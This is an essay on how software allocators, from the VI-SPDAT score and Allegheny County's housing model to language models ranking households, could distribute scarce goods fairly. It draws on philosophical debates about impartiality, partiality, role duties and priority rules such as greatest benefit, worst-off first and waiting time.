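# Fixed rules or judgement: how artificial agents should allocate scarce goods fairly

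## What does it mean for an artificial agent to allocate impartially?

Allocation means deciding who gets a good when there is not enough of it for everyone with a claim to it. A claim is a reason to think that the good is due to a particular person, which is different from a reason to think that giving it to them would be useful. Donor organs, subsidised flats and emergency beds are standard cases. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) expresses the condition as B < N, where N is the number of people who need something and B is the number of units that exist. Someone will go without whatever the allocator does, so the allocator must decide who, and on what ground.

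Caseworkers, nurses and benefits officers have mostly decided who gets scarce goods, with the help of forms and guidelines, but software now does part of this work. In allocation, an artificial agent is any software system that makes such decisions or carries them out, from a one-page formula to a language model that reads a person's file.

### Three kinds of artificial allocator

American services for homeless people include an example of each main kind. These examples are easier to compare because they all involve roughly the same good, a place in supported housing.

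The simplest way to allocate impartially is to use a fixed scoring formula. OrgCode Consulting's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), usually called the VI-SPDAT, is a questionnaire for people who need housing. Its first question lists seven things, including a safe place to sleep, a bathroom, food and water, and the interviewer marks which of them the person can get on most days. The person gets one point whether they lack one of these things or all seven. In a well-known earlier edition, total scores ran from 0 to 17. A score of 3 or less brought no housing help, 4 to 8 made a person eligible for temporary help, and 9 or more for permanent supportive housing. Over a thousand North American communities have used some form of the questionnaire, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), though it has since lost favour.

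A trained predictor gets its weights from data. In 2020 Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT interview with a statistical model that draws on administrative records. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) studies how the change affected racial disparities. The model estimates how likely four events are over the next twelve months if the person stays unhoused. The events, listed in the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), are a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and a stay in a shelter or enrolment with a street outreach team. Scores run from 1 to 10, and each event becomes more likely as the score rises.

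According to the figures in Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), if one person went on to suffer a given event and another did not, the updated model ranks the first above the second between 66 and 72 per cent of the time, depending on the event. Random ranking would do so 50 per cent of the time. People chose the four events, and so chose what counts as harm, but no official decided by hand how much weight to give each item in the records.

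A language model can read a household's answers directly, as a caseworker would. Pokharel and colleagues tried this with questionnaire answers that services in St. Louis had collected from 2021 to 2024. In their prompt, they described two services, emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing (longer-term, with case management), and asked the model which of two households should get the transitional place. The prompt mentioned need and available resources but gave no points or weights. The researchers gave the model a random sample of about 40 per cent of all possible pairs, then combined its choices into a single ranking of all the households.

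In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort automation by where the decision scheme comes from. Programmers can encode rules that people have already written, use machine learning to reproduce people's past informal judgements, or have a computer find patterns that predict some outcome and base decisions on those patterns. The VI-SPDAT score uses written rules, and Allegheny's model uses predictions. A general-purpose language model does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is closest to reproducing human judgement, but nobody trained it specifically on past housing decisions.

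### Rules and judgement

A rule is an instruction that determines the decision from features listed in advance. For example, "longest wait first" determines which of two patients has priority from the dates they joined the list, and anyone who has those dates can check the answer.

"Most urgent, all things considered", by contrast, names an aim without specifying which features bear on it. Someone has to decide whether one patient's breathlessness matters more than another's pain, or how much more serious a fever is in a man with a recent transplant than in a healthy adult. Judgement is deciding which features matter, and how much, when the case arises. Discretion is permission to use judgement. An official can have discretion but poor judgement, or good judgement that the rules don't allow her to use.

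In practice, fixed rules and judgement are mixed. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes triage nurses and caseworkers as applying professional judgement guided by standard instruments, such as the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts emergency patients into five levels of urgency. *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County DHS, 2023) likewise presents the county's model as decision support, which allows staff to depart from the score. Most written rules also need some judgement to interpret, because their terms are vague in borderline cases.

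The choice between a rule and judgement is also separate from the choice of aim. Most homelessness services in the United States share the aim of putting the greatest need first, according to *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021), but they try to identify it sometimes with a score and sometimes through a case officer's discretion.

Of the three machines, the scoring formula is a rule. The trained predictor is also a rule once training has ended, because a fixed list of inputs determines the score, even if the calculation is too long for anyone to recite. A language model asked an open question about two households is doing something much more like judgement. But this depends on the instruction rather than the machine, since the same model would be following a rule if someone gave it the waiting times and told it to put the longest first.

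Developers of language models face a general choice between rules and judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to manipulate. It also says that rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly in unforeseen ones can defeat their purpose. None of these considerations concerns favouritism. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, accepting some loss of predictability and ease of evaluation, but uses rules where errors would be severe.

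### Impartial towards whom, and in what respect?

We learn very little from hearing that a person is impartial unless we also know in what respect and towards whom. In *Impartiality*, the philosopher Bernard Gert (2005) defines the term relative to both. An agent A is impartial in a respect R towards a group G exactly when A's conduct in that respect does not depend at all on which members of G gain or lose by it.

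Whether someone is impartial depends on both the respect and the group in question. Gert illustrates the respect with a teacher who marks her pupils' exams without favour but calls on the boys more often than the girls. She is impartial towards the same class in marking but not in calling on pupils. For the group, he compares two baseball umpires, neither of whom cares which team wins. One likes high-scoring games and the other low-scoring ones, and each bends close calls accordingly. Both are impartial between the teams but not between pitchers and batters.

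The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a case in which the standard for impartiality depends on the group. A professor with five children sits on a hiring committee. To be impartial among the candidates, she must choose by merit, but impartiality among her children means caring for them equally, regardless of merit.

A housing score also needs a specified group and a specified respect in which it is impartial. The group might be every adult who asked the county for help this year, and the respect might be the order in which the county offers them flats. A formula could be perfectly impartial in this sense while people one mile over the county line get nothing, because they are not in the group. Gert holds that it makes no sense to look for an impartial method of picking the group, since impartiality presupposes one. If he is right, whoever chose the group has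 to defend that choice on grounds other than the agent's impartiality.

Gert also rejects the common view that impartiality means treating like cases alike. He imagines a disgruntled umpire who changes the size of the strike zone (the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike) every three innings, without regard to which team benefits. This umpire is inconsistent and bad at the job, but still impartial between the teams. The distinction also applies to software, where consistency is much easier to measure than impartiality. Pokharel and colleagues test language models by counting circular verdicts, in which household A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. They note that this count cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias.

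Other definitions start from how the decider thinks. *Impartiality* (Cullity, 2013) treats impartiality primarily as a property of deliberation, which is impartial when the deliberator's own interests, preferences or loyalties do not unduly influence it. This is closer to everyday usage but harder to apply to a scoring formula, which does not deliberate and has no loyalties. Deciding what counts as "unduly" also requires a moral judgement. Gert's definition requires neither deliberation nor that judgement, so it is more convenient for machines.

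Partiality is narrower than the absence of impartiality. It means giving someone's interests extra weight because of their relation to the decision-maker, such as being a daughter, friend, fellow citizen or client. Philosophers dispute whether this is ever right. A formula that deducted points for belonging to a particular religion would fail Gert's test among applicants of different faiths, but it would not be partial in this sense because it has no relation to any of them.

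An impartial procedure is not always a good one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father has one heirloom and two sons, Bill and Phil. He tosses a coin to decide who gets it, although he has already promised it to Phil several times. The toss is completely impartial between the sons, but it ignores the claim that the promise gave Phil. Using a fairer coin would not help, because the procedure would still exclude a consideration that ought to count. An agent that allocates by lottery, or by any other feature chosen for its neutrality, can make the same mistake.

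### Three places to look for impartiality

Allocation is a problem for Gert's definition. A rule such as "greatest need first" requires the allocator to consider who would benefit, because it selects some members of the group over others. On a strict reading of the definition, little besides a lottery would be impartial.

The philosopher Brad Hooker raises this objection in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* and proposes instead that applying a rule impartially consists in "being guided solely by the distinctions identified as relevant by the rule". A manager who pays bonuses for productivity is impartial if she is guided by past productivity and not by her likes and dislikes, even though the productive workers gain every time.

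The condition makes some difference when a rule is open to interpretation. In Hooker's example, Ivan must reward people in proportion to their contribution. He ranks feats of strength above planning and innovation, which is a defensible reading of "contribution", but he chose it because he likes strong people better than clever ones. He is therefore not applying the rule impartially, though an auditor who saw only the rewards could not tell, because every reward falls within the reasonable range.

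Hooker restated the condition in 2013, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this version, an agent fails to apply a rule impartially if and only if partiality at least sometimes guides the agent and this conflicts with following the distinctions that the rule makes pivotal. The two versions seem to give different results for erratic behaviour. A clerk who misorders a waiting list at random fails the earlier test, because he is not guided solely by the rule's distinctions, but passes the later one, because partiality doesn't guide him. On this point, Hooker's later view is close to the one Gert illustrates with his umpire.

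Applying rules is only one of three levels at which Hooker looks for impartiality. Take an official who assigns council flats from a list.

- She may apply the rules impartially, which means that she takes names in the order the list prescribes and does not move a friend up.
- She may use impartial benevolence as a direct guide to what she does. A benefit to any one person then counts exactly as much with her as a benefit of the same size to anyone else, and she gives each flat to whoever would gain most from it, whatever the list prescribes. Hooker points out that somebody who lived wholly by this standard would also send an employer's money to Oxfam, given the chance to get away with it.
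- She, or more likely the council, may assess the rules impartially, which means choosing between a waiting list and a points scheme without giving extra weight to those who happen to be close to the chooser.

Hooker thinks that applying good rules impartially is almost always appropriate, while direct benevolence is appropriate only sometimes. Applying rules impartially does not guarantee that they were chosen impartially, or vice versa. In his example, Stephan campaigns for a code of rules because it will advantage his own group, but once it is in force he applies it to everyone without favour. An impartial assessment may also select rules that leave people free to favour their families. Philosophers call this first-order partiality under second-order impartiality, where the first order is the single decision and the second is the choice of rules.

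### Why rules and impartiality are separate questions

Following a rule and playing no favourites are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Allocating by judgement therefore need not introduce favouritism, though it is easy to suspect that it does.

| | Impartial | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A waiting list that offers the next flat to whoever registered first | A school that admits the brothers and sisters of its present pupils before other children |
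| **Judgement** | A triage doctor who decides which of two strangers to see first | A parent who decides how much of a free weekend to give her own child and how much to a neighbour's |

A small change can make an allocation partial without changing whether it is made by rule or by judgement. If the waiting list gains a clause that puts relatives of housing staff at the top, it is still a rule and as easy to check as before, but it is now partial. If the doctor's brother is in one of the two beds and she lets that sway her, she is still using judgement but is no longer impartial.

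The school is the least obvious of the four cases. Its rule favours some children because the school already serves their families, so the content of the rule is partial. Yet a secretary who grants a place to every qualifying sibling, including those whose parents she dislikes, applies the rule impartially by Hooker's test. The justification may be impartial too, since the school could defend the rule on grounds that any family could accept, such as the difficulty of taking two small children to different schools at the same time.

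The parent has no formula for the weekend and would probably think it odd to want one. She favours her child over the neighbour's, but if she has two children, she may still be scrupulously impartial between them.

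## When, if ever, is it right to favour someone?

Few people would think worse of a parent for favouring her own child with most of a free weekend, and many would if she divided the time equally with the child next door. Most of these people also believe that the neighbour's child matters just as much as hers. Philosophers who try to reconcile these beliefs fall roughly into two camps. Impartialists hold that favouring someone is wrong unless it has an impartial justification at some deeper level. Partialists hold that some favouritism is right, even admirable, without such a justification.

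### The archbishop and the chambermaid

William Godwin gave a stark example of the impartialist view in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A rescuer can save only one of two people from a burning building. One is François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write his novel *Telemachus*, and the other is a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and each of them will then do good to others.

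He then supposes that the chambermaid is the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, and argues that this makes no difference. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asks, that could overturn the truth about whose life is more valuable? When he revised the book, he changed the chambermaid to a valet and the mother to a father or brother, but still argued for saving Fénelon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) attributes to Godwin a strong form of first-order impartiality, the kind that applies to every decision. It also places him closer to perfectionism than to utilitarianism, because he connected usefulness with truth and wisdom. This connection helps explain how he could give a book more weight than a mother.

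Godwin rejected gratitude as a reason to favour someone, even a father who looked after me when I was helpless. He thought that a benefactor deserves esteem for his goodwill, but that the goodwill is worth the same whoever received the benefit. If I rank my benefactor above yours and you rank yours above mine, we cannot both be right, because the same man cannot be both better and worse than his neighbour.

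This argument works only if preferring someone means ranking his worth. A son who pulls his father from a fire is not usually claiming that his father is the better man. He may think he has a reason to save his father that other people lack, in which case he and his neighbour can each be right to save a different person. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, while an agent-neutral reason applies to anyone who can act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with a dinner. Anyone who can buy Mary a dinner she will enjoy has a reason to do so, because her enjoyment is good. Peter, who is her friend, may have a further reason that Paul lacks, even if Paul is better placed to pay. Much of the dispute over partiality is about whether any agent-relative reasons exist, or whether the reasons that seem agent-relative are all really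 agent-neutral.

One can reject Godwin's verdict without being a partialist. Even if the chambermaid were a stranger to the rescuer, she might still have a complaint, because Godwin compares how useful the two lives are without considering whether she has a claim to rescue. Treating both people identically would not help her, since only one can be rescued and both would be left to burn. Many philosophers therefore say that impartiality requires treating people as equals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as treating them according to their rights, their legitimate claims and what they deserve. A court that gave every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them all the same but fail to meet this requirement.

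Henry Sidgwick later stated the impartialist position more abstractly, in two principles he thought self-evident. The first is that one person's good is no more important than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as he can bring it about, and not merely at some part of it. Thomas Nagel accepts the first principle but questions whether it should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has our own life to lead. The mother can accept that her child's good matters no more than the neighbour's child's from the point of view of the universe, but it takes a further argument to show that she should give them equal weight herself.

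Peter Singer has argued that Godwin's conclusion applies to ordinary life, not just to rare emergencies such as burning buildings. People in rich countries can save lives by giving money to charity, so whenever they spend it on themselves or their families, they are choosing who lives.

### Williams, Cottingham and Scheffler

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Many impartialists would allow him to save her, and could give a general principle that permits it. Williams objected to the man thinking of the principle at all. If he thinks that she is his wife, and that in such situations a man may save his wife, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. So a moral theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about why a decent person acts.

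Williams's objection from integrity concerns what he called "ground projects", the commitments that make a person who she is and give her reasons to carry on living. Suppose that a woman has spent thirty years building up a village school. If she must always do whatever produces the most good, she must leave the school as soon as her work would do slightly more good elsewhere, and return if that changes. She could work at the school on those terms, but it is hard to see how she could be committed to it. Williams concluded that someone who gives up her ground projects, even because morality requires it, may be left with no reason to be moral or to do anything else.

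This seems too strong as a psychological claim, since people lose faiths, marriages and careers and find other things to live for. But Williams needs only the weaker claim that a morality which treats every commitment as provisional requires people to give up something they could not live well without. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, accept this and reply that morality is very demanding. James Griffin answers that norms have to fit the creatures who live by them, and that an act cannot be a duty if a normal human being could not be motivated to do it.

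Responding to cases like Godwin's in the 1980s, John Cottingham thought that a parent who left his child to burn because someone else in the building would contribute more to the general welfare would deserve contempt rather than admiration. His defence of partiality belongs to a tradition that first asks how to live well, as ancient philosophers did, and then asks how much room is left for impartial demands. On this view, favouring one's family is part of a good life and needs no separate justification.

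In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler kept the impartial ranking of outcomes but gave each person permission to do less than the best, which he called the agent-centred prerogative. In simplified form, an agent may multiply her own interests by some number M before comparing them with everyone else's. She may then choose a benefit b for herself over a larger benefit B for others if M × b is at least B. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, gives the example of a person who might permissibly take one unit of happiness for herself when she could have given five to a stranger. On the simplified formula, this requires an M of at least 5. If she may also give two units to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, her friend's interests need a multiplier of at least 2.5. The formula limits favouritism, which is an advantage over appealing to love alone, but it does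 not specify what the limit should be.

A prerogative is also only a permission, so someone who waives it and helps the stranger has done nothing wrong. Yet the father in Cottingham's example seems to have done something terrible. To explain that, partialists appeal to associative duties, which people owe to particular others because of a relationship. These duties can require greater sacrifices than the general duty to help. A parent might have to risk her life to pull her child out of a river, but not to save a stranger. Associative duties can also take priority over the general duty, so that a person might have to help her sister even when a stranger's need is somewhat more urgent.

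One objection to associative duties is that they bind people who never chose them, as nobody chooses their parents. Another, which matters more for questions about scarce goods, is that these duties disadvantage outsiders. Lange presents this objection with a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe one another the same things. Then A and B become friends. Besides the friendship itself, they gain a stronger claim on each other's help, so when A can help only one person, C always misses out. People who already have the rewards of friendship thus gain a further advantage over someone who may be needier.

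One reply is that A and B now owe each other more without owing C any less. This is reasonable when A can help both B and C. It offers C very little when A has only one lifeboat seat to give, because A's extra duty to B then decides who gets it.

### Projects, relationships or the person

Suppose that some partiality is justified. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies it, and Lange sorts their answers into three groups.

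Williams, Susan Wolf and Sarah Stroud defend favouring some people over others by appealing to projects. People need to be able to pursue the things that give their lives meaning, and nobody could do so if they always had to be impartial. But projects seem to explain permissions much better than duties. A man who loves playing the drums may practise when he could be doing more good, but he wrongs nobody if he gives the drums up, whereas a father who gives up his daughter wrongs her. Stroud answers that many relationships are joint projects, and that sharing a project with someone can create duties to them. This is plausible for a marriage, but less so for a parent's relationship with a newborn baby, who has not yet joined any project.

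The duty to the daughter is easier to explain if it comes from the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny holds that personal relationships are valuable for their own sake and that this value grounds special obligations. Scheffler, in later work, argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as giving you reasons to treat the other person specially. Simon Keller objects that this view focuses on the wrong thing, because a woman who sits up all night with a sick friend is thinking about the friend, not the friendship. Kolodny can reply that people often value a relationship by attending to the person they share it with.

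On Keller's individuals view, the reasons to favour a friend come from facts about the friend. A friend in hospital is frightened and in pain, and she is worth comforting. The friendship is an enabler, a background condition that explains why these facts count as reasons for this particular agent, rather than a further reason. But a stranger in the next bed may be just as frightened and just as worth comforting. If friendship has to be present before such facts count as reasons, the stranger's fear gives the visitor no reason to comfort her, which is hard to believe. If the stranger's fear does count, Keller still has to explain why the friend's counts for more. Errol Lord raises a similar objection, that the individuals view explains the priority of friends by denying that strangers have claims on us.

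None of these accounts covers every case, and some philosophers combine them. They might say that the other person's need provides the reason and a shared history strengthens it. That seems the most promising approach, though it doesn't specify how much a shared history adds, just as Scheffler leaves the value of M open.

### Does partiality reduce to something impartial?

Sidgwick thought that special duties were ordinary duties applied to special circumstances, which would leave much less to argue about. Affection moves people to do good to a small circle, and if morality stifled it, there would be very little left to counter selfishness. People also come to expect help from those close to them and suffer when it does not arrive. Later consequentialists add that we usually know best what our own friends and children need. On this account, everyone has the same basic duty to do as much good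 as possible, and we each carry out our part by helping those close to us.

Godwin conceded that, in ordinary cases, a man should provide for his wife and children before strangers, as long as society distributes help so haphazardly that each person needs someone to turn to. He added that this argument fails whenever a more urgent case arises.

If a person has reason to favour her friend only because this usually does the most good, she has no such reason when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on special obligations gives an example. If she can give x units of good to her friend or x + 1 to a stranger, and there are no side effects, then on this view she must benefit the stranger. A consequentialist might respond by counting it as good in itself when people look after their own friends. But then she ought to neglect her friends whenever doing so would get two other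 people to look after theirs, so she still has no special reason to care for her own.

Other, less ambitious reductions suggest that a duty to a friend is a duty to keep an implicit promise, to show gratitude, or to help someone we have allowed to depend on us. These proposals make partiality less mysterious, but not all of them make it impartial. A promise binds one particular person to another, so it already gives an agent-relative reason. Reducing the duties of friendship to promises therefore explains one special obligation by another, and Godwin would reject both.

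Lange explains that the source of partiality matters greatly for moral theory. If partiality derives from something impartial, we can keep the impartial theories and treat favouritism as one of their applications. If some partiality is basic, any theory that starts only from everyone's equal importance leaves out part of morality.

Defenders of basic partiality often argue from motives. Keller writes that it would be depressing if people who act out of love were systematically mistaken about their reasons. But a depressing claim can still be true, and people's motives are weak evidence of why they have a duty. A man who hurries to meet a friend on time may be thinking only about the friend, but he is obliged to hurry because he promised. R. Jay Wallace, who believes in basic duties of partiality, concedes that there is no conclusive argument for them, and Lange calls the debate an impasse.

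### Partial acts under impartial principles

Many impartialists avoid Godwin's conclusion by demanding impartiality only at the second order, where we assess rules, institutions or a person's settled habits rather than single decisions. The best rules, institutions or habits may allow a great deal of favouritism, but such a theory is still impartialist because partiality must always be justified by an impartial standard.

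Peter Railton, Brad Hooker and Brian Barry each developed a version. Their views differ on a case in which permitted favouritism leads to a clearly worse outcome. Suppose Ruth can drive one person to hospital tonight. Going now would spare her friend Tom a week of severe pain, or Omar, a stranger, two months of the same pain. Nobody else can drive them, and the choice will have no lasting effect on Ruth's character or her friendship with Tom. She takes Tom. Godwin would say she acted wrongly, since Omar's loss is more than eight times as large.

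Railton agrees with Godwin that what makes an act right is that no available alternative would do more good. But he thinks that people who consulted this standard before every kindness could not form close friendships, and that such friendships are among the most valuable things in life. So someone who accepts the standard has good reason to become someone who often does not consult it. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. She cultivates a disposition to favour her friends and keeps it as long as it does more good in the long run than any alternative disposition would, even though it will sometimes lead her to an act that is not the best available.

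On this view, Ruth was right to become a loyal friend and wrong to drive Tom. Richard Arneson, discussing the view, accepts that it can be "morally right to form the intention to do what is morally wrong", and he rightly sees no contradiction in this. But friendship then becomes a regular source of wrongdoing, even if nobody is to blame, and few people see their friendships that way. Railton could add that the best disposition would give way when the gap is as wide as it is here. But it would not give way at some smaller gaps, and in those cases the loyal friend would still be acting wrongly.

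Hooker's rule consequentialism avoids this verdict by changing what makes an act right. An act is right if the best code of rules permits it, whether or not the act has the best results on that occasion. The best code is the one that would do the most good if people generally adopted it, counting each person's interests equally. Hooker expects this code to leave considerable room for partiality. If it allows people to put friends first in cases like this one, Ruth did nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

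If the reason for having the code is to do good, why should Ruth follow it on a night when breaking it would do more good? Some philosophers doubt that Hooker's theory is consequentialist, because it gives each person the aim of keeping the rules herself rather than getting them kept as widely as possible. That is mainly a question of classification. A more practical worry is that the verdict on Ruth depends on whether the best code permits favouritism at eight to one or only at two to one. Under Hooker's theory, the answer turns on how whole societies would fare under rules that nobody has tried, and we have little prospect of finding that out.

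In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry builds on T. M. Scanlon's work by asking which rules nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free agreement, rather than which rules produce the most good. Everyone making such an agreement has, or hopes to have, friends and plans of their own. They would all have grounds to reject a rule that made them weigh every choice as a judge would, so rules that leave private life largely free can win general acceptance. They would also have every reason to reject a rule that let actual judges favour their friends. Barry objects that consequentialists extend to all conduct a standard that common sense reserves for judges and bureaucrats on duty.

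To apply Barry's test to Ruth, we have to ask what objection Omar could make. If he has friends who would drive him on some other night, he both gains and loses from the permission, and his objection is modest. But he may be like C in the three-person society, with nobody who would put him first. Then he loses out because of everyone else's friendships and gets nothing in return, so his grounds for rejecting the rule look much stronger. Barry's test identifies the right complaint, and I think it does so more clearly than counting benefits, but someone still has to decide when a rejection is reasonable.

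The theories agree that Ruth should help Omar if he would die without treatment. A code that let her spare Tom a week of pain while Omar died would have terrible results, and nobody could expect a person in Omar's place to accept it. Railton would want a friend's loyalty to give way, and so would most partialists, since few of them think that friendship outweighs everything. The theories differ over intermediate cases, and over what justifies the favouritism they allow. They share an answer to Williams, which is that Ruth need not be thinking of the impartial justification when she picks up her car keys. Anyone who finds this evasive is probably returning to the argument from motives, which holds that she ought to act on the reasons that justify her choice.

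### The detached judge

Second-order theories need a standpoint from which to compare rules, and an old proposal is to imagine a suitable spectator. Adam Smith wrote that to weigh our own interests against another person's, we must see both through the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us. Godwin pictured an angelic being who views us from above, free of our prejudices. In 1952 Roderick Firth developed the idea into the ideal observer theory, which holds that correct moral judgements simply are the ones an ideal observer would make. Firth's observer knows all the relevant non-moral facts, has no particular interests and feels no emotions.

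Critics doubt that such a being would judge well, or at all. Richard Brandt thought it unclear whether a purely disinterested being would support a moral system. Margaret Urban Walker argued that the theory demands knowledge and mental powers far beyond any human's. A judge so remote from human lives may have little guidance to offer people. Marilyn Friedman added that even if someone did reach the impartial standpoint, nobody, including that person, could independently confirm it.

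Iris Marion Young rejected the ideal of impartiality altogether. She argued that nobody can reason about a moral question without understanding its substance, and that people always understand it from a particular social and historical position. She also argued that nobody has a motive to resolve the question unless the outcome matters to them, and that people whose class, race or sex has placed them differently cannot fully adopt one another's point of view. For instance, someone who has never needed help to wash and dress may know exactly how long a disabled man waits for his carer each morning and still not grasp what the wait is like.

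A defender can make the ideal observer less cold by adding compassion and practical wisdom to the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard objection, which goes back to C. D. Broad. If the observer is ideal because she always judges correctly, and a correct judgement is whatever the ideal observer would judge, the theory is circular and cannot help anyone who does not already know the answer.

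The charge of circularity is fair against practical wisdom, which is hard to define except as a talent for getting things right. It is less obviously fair against compassion, since we can describe a compassionate person without first settling what is right. But when two patients need one bed, an observer can feel compassion for both, so the theorist must say how much compassion the observer has and for whom. If the answer is "the proper amount", the definition is circular again. Loyalty is harder still, because an observer who is loyal to her own country is a poor guide for foreigners, while one with no loyalties may be a poor guide for anybody who has a country or a family.

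Amartya Sen has a more modest proposal, which he traces to Smith. He distinguishes closed impartiality, where only the members of a fixed group count in the assessment, from open impartiality, which also requires adequate attention to the viewpoints of outsiders. On his account, being impartial means seeking out many perspectives, including distant ones that may expose a local prejudice, and doesn't require a view from nowhere. This meets part of Friedman's worry, because it is far easier to check whether a committee listened to disabled patients than whether its members achieved a detached state of mind. Sen's proposal doesn't settle what the committee should do when the people it has heard still disagree.

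### Judges, examiners and officials

Partialists and impartialists largely agree that certain roles require first-order impartiality. The usual examples are judges, umpires, examiners, hiring committee members and public officials. Almost nobody on either side thinks that a judge may favour her brother in court. Ruth may perhaps drive Tom to hospital before Omar, but if she were the nurse in charge of admissions, it would be wrong for her to admit Tom first because he was her friend.

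They disagree about why a judge should be impartial. For Godwin, her impartiality needs no special explanation, because everyone should be impartial all the time. Railton could say that courts produce better results when judges have a firm disposition to ignore their friends. Hooker would ask whether the rules for the office belong to the best code, and Barry would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Someone who traces special duties to promises might say that the judge promised to decide on the merits when she accepted the post. A partialist can treat impartiality as a virtue in its own right, or as part of justice, which is one virtue alongside loyalty.

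Having a role cannot be the whole explanation, because some roles require partiality. A defence lawyer who gave the prosecution's interests equal weight would fail her client. What the role is for must matter, and perhaps also whose goods the role-holder is handing out. A father may give his daughter his own savings, but if he uses his job as a housing official to give her a council flat, he is giving away something that isn't his.

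These explanations can disagree about particular cases. Suppose an examiner is marking her daughter's paper, which falls one mark short of a pass. There is no limit on the number of passes, nobody will ever find out, and the daughter would make an excellent nurse. A consequentialist who judges acts one at a time has to approve of the extra mark if it would do the most good, although he may prefer examiners who would never consider it. The extra mark is wrong on the promissory account, however well things turn out, unless the people the examiner made her promise to release her from it.

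The case poses a different problem for partialists. If loyalty to a daughter is a basic moral reason, we would expect it to count for something in the examination room, even if other reasons outweigh it. But most people think it should not count at all. So partialists have to explain how taking on a role can entirely exclude a reason that carries so much weight at home.

There is also evidence that good intentions are not enough to exclude partiality. Keller and Stroud have both argued that friendship affects what we believe as well as what we do, since good friends look harder for innocent explanations and are slower to think badly of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on implicit bias strongly suggests that people can be biased while believing they are completely impartial. An examiner marking her daughter's paper might sincerely try to forget whose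 it is and still read a half-finished answer more generously. She therefore has good reason to pass the paper to a colleague, whatever the right account of her duty is.

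## Which impartial rule is the fair one?

An allocator with no friends among the candidates still has to decide what should count in a candidate's favour, just as an examiner who takes over the paper of a colleague's daughter still needs a marking scheme. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment and three patients who need it, all strangers to the doctor in charge.

| Patient | Years of life without treatment | Years of life with treatment | Gain | Time on the list |
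|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 10 | shorter |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | shorter |
| C | 2 | 8 | 6 | longest |

If the doctor treats whoever will gain most, she treats A. If she puts the worst-off first, she treats B, who will otherwise die at once. If she goes by waiting time, she treats C. In all three cases, she would pass Hooker's test for applying a rule impartially, as long as she looked only at the years or the dates.

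She could also draw lots. If each patient has an equal chance, the expected gain (the average over many draws) is (10 + 4 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 6.7 years. If each patient's chance is proportional to the gain, A has a 50 per cent chance, B 20 and C 30, and the expected gain is 7.6 years. We therefore cannot tell from the doctor's impartiality alone which patient she will treat.

### Benefit, need and waiting

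The argument for treating A is that a year of life matters equally whoever lives it, so the doctor should save as many years as she can. If she treats A, the three patients will live 13 years between them, compared with 9 if she treats C and 7 if she treats B. Many health services use a version of this rule that counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in poor health is worth less than a year in full health.

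The bioethicist John Harris objected that this rule gives people less because they are old or disabled. Savulescu (2025) explains in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that, for Harris, the value of a life depends on how much the person wants to go on living, not on its length or quality. If B wants his four years as much as A wants her ten, their lives are equally valuable and they should have equal chances.

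Assumptions about who will benefit may also be mistaken. Savulescu cites a 2024 study which found that major American centres for children's heart transplants had listed only 26 patients with Down syndrome between 1992 and 2020. Those patients did about as well as other children, although doctors had presumably picked the most promising cases.

B has the most obvious complaint if the doctor treats someone else, since A and C will each live at least a year anyway. Treating B is also the only choice that leaves every patient with at least one year. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, adds a social reason for putting the worst-off first. Transplant services commonly favour sicker patients, even when treating healthier ones earlier might do more good overall, because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them.

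But this rule puts no limit on what other patients may have to give up. If the treatment gave B only one extra month, he would still come before A, who would lose ten years. The rule also leaves unclear which patient is worst off. If B is 80 and A is 20, B is sicker, but A will have had far less life if she dies next year. Harris himself proposed a "fair innings" of about 70 years, below which everyone's claim is equal. Savulescu reports that the public goes further, strongly preferring to save the younger of two patients even when both would gain the same number of years. An agent that has to help the worst-off first therefore needs to know whether to compare people's present health or their whole lives.

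Ranking people by waiting time avoids these comparisons. Anyone can check a date, nobody has to decide whose life is worth more, and everyone who joins the list can expect a turn. If C has made plans around her place on the list, she may have something like a promise to rely on, as Phil did with the heirloom. But an early date may only show that C fell ill first, or that her doctor referred her promptly. Savulescu describes "first come, first served" as a lottery in which timing determines who lives. Doctors find it comfortable because nobody seems to be making a decision, but it can mean giving a ventilator to someone with almost no chance of surviving.

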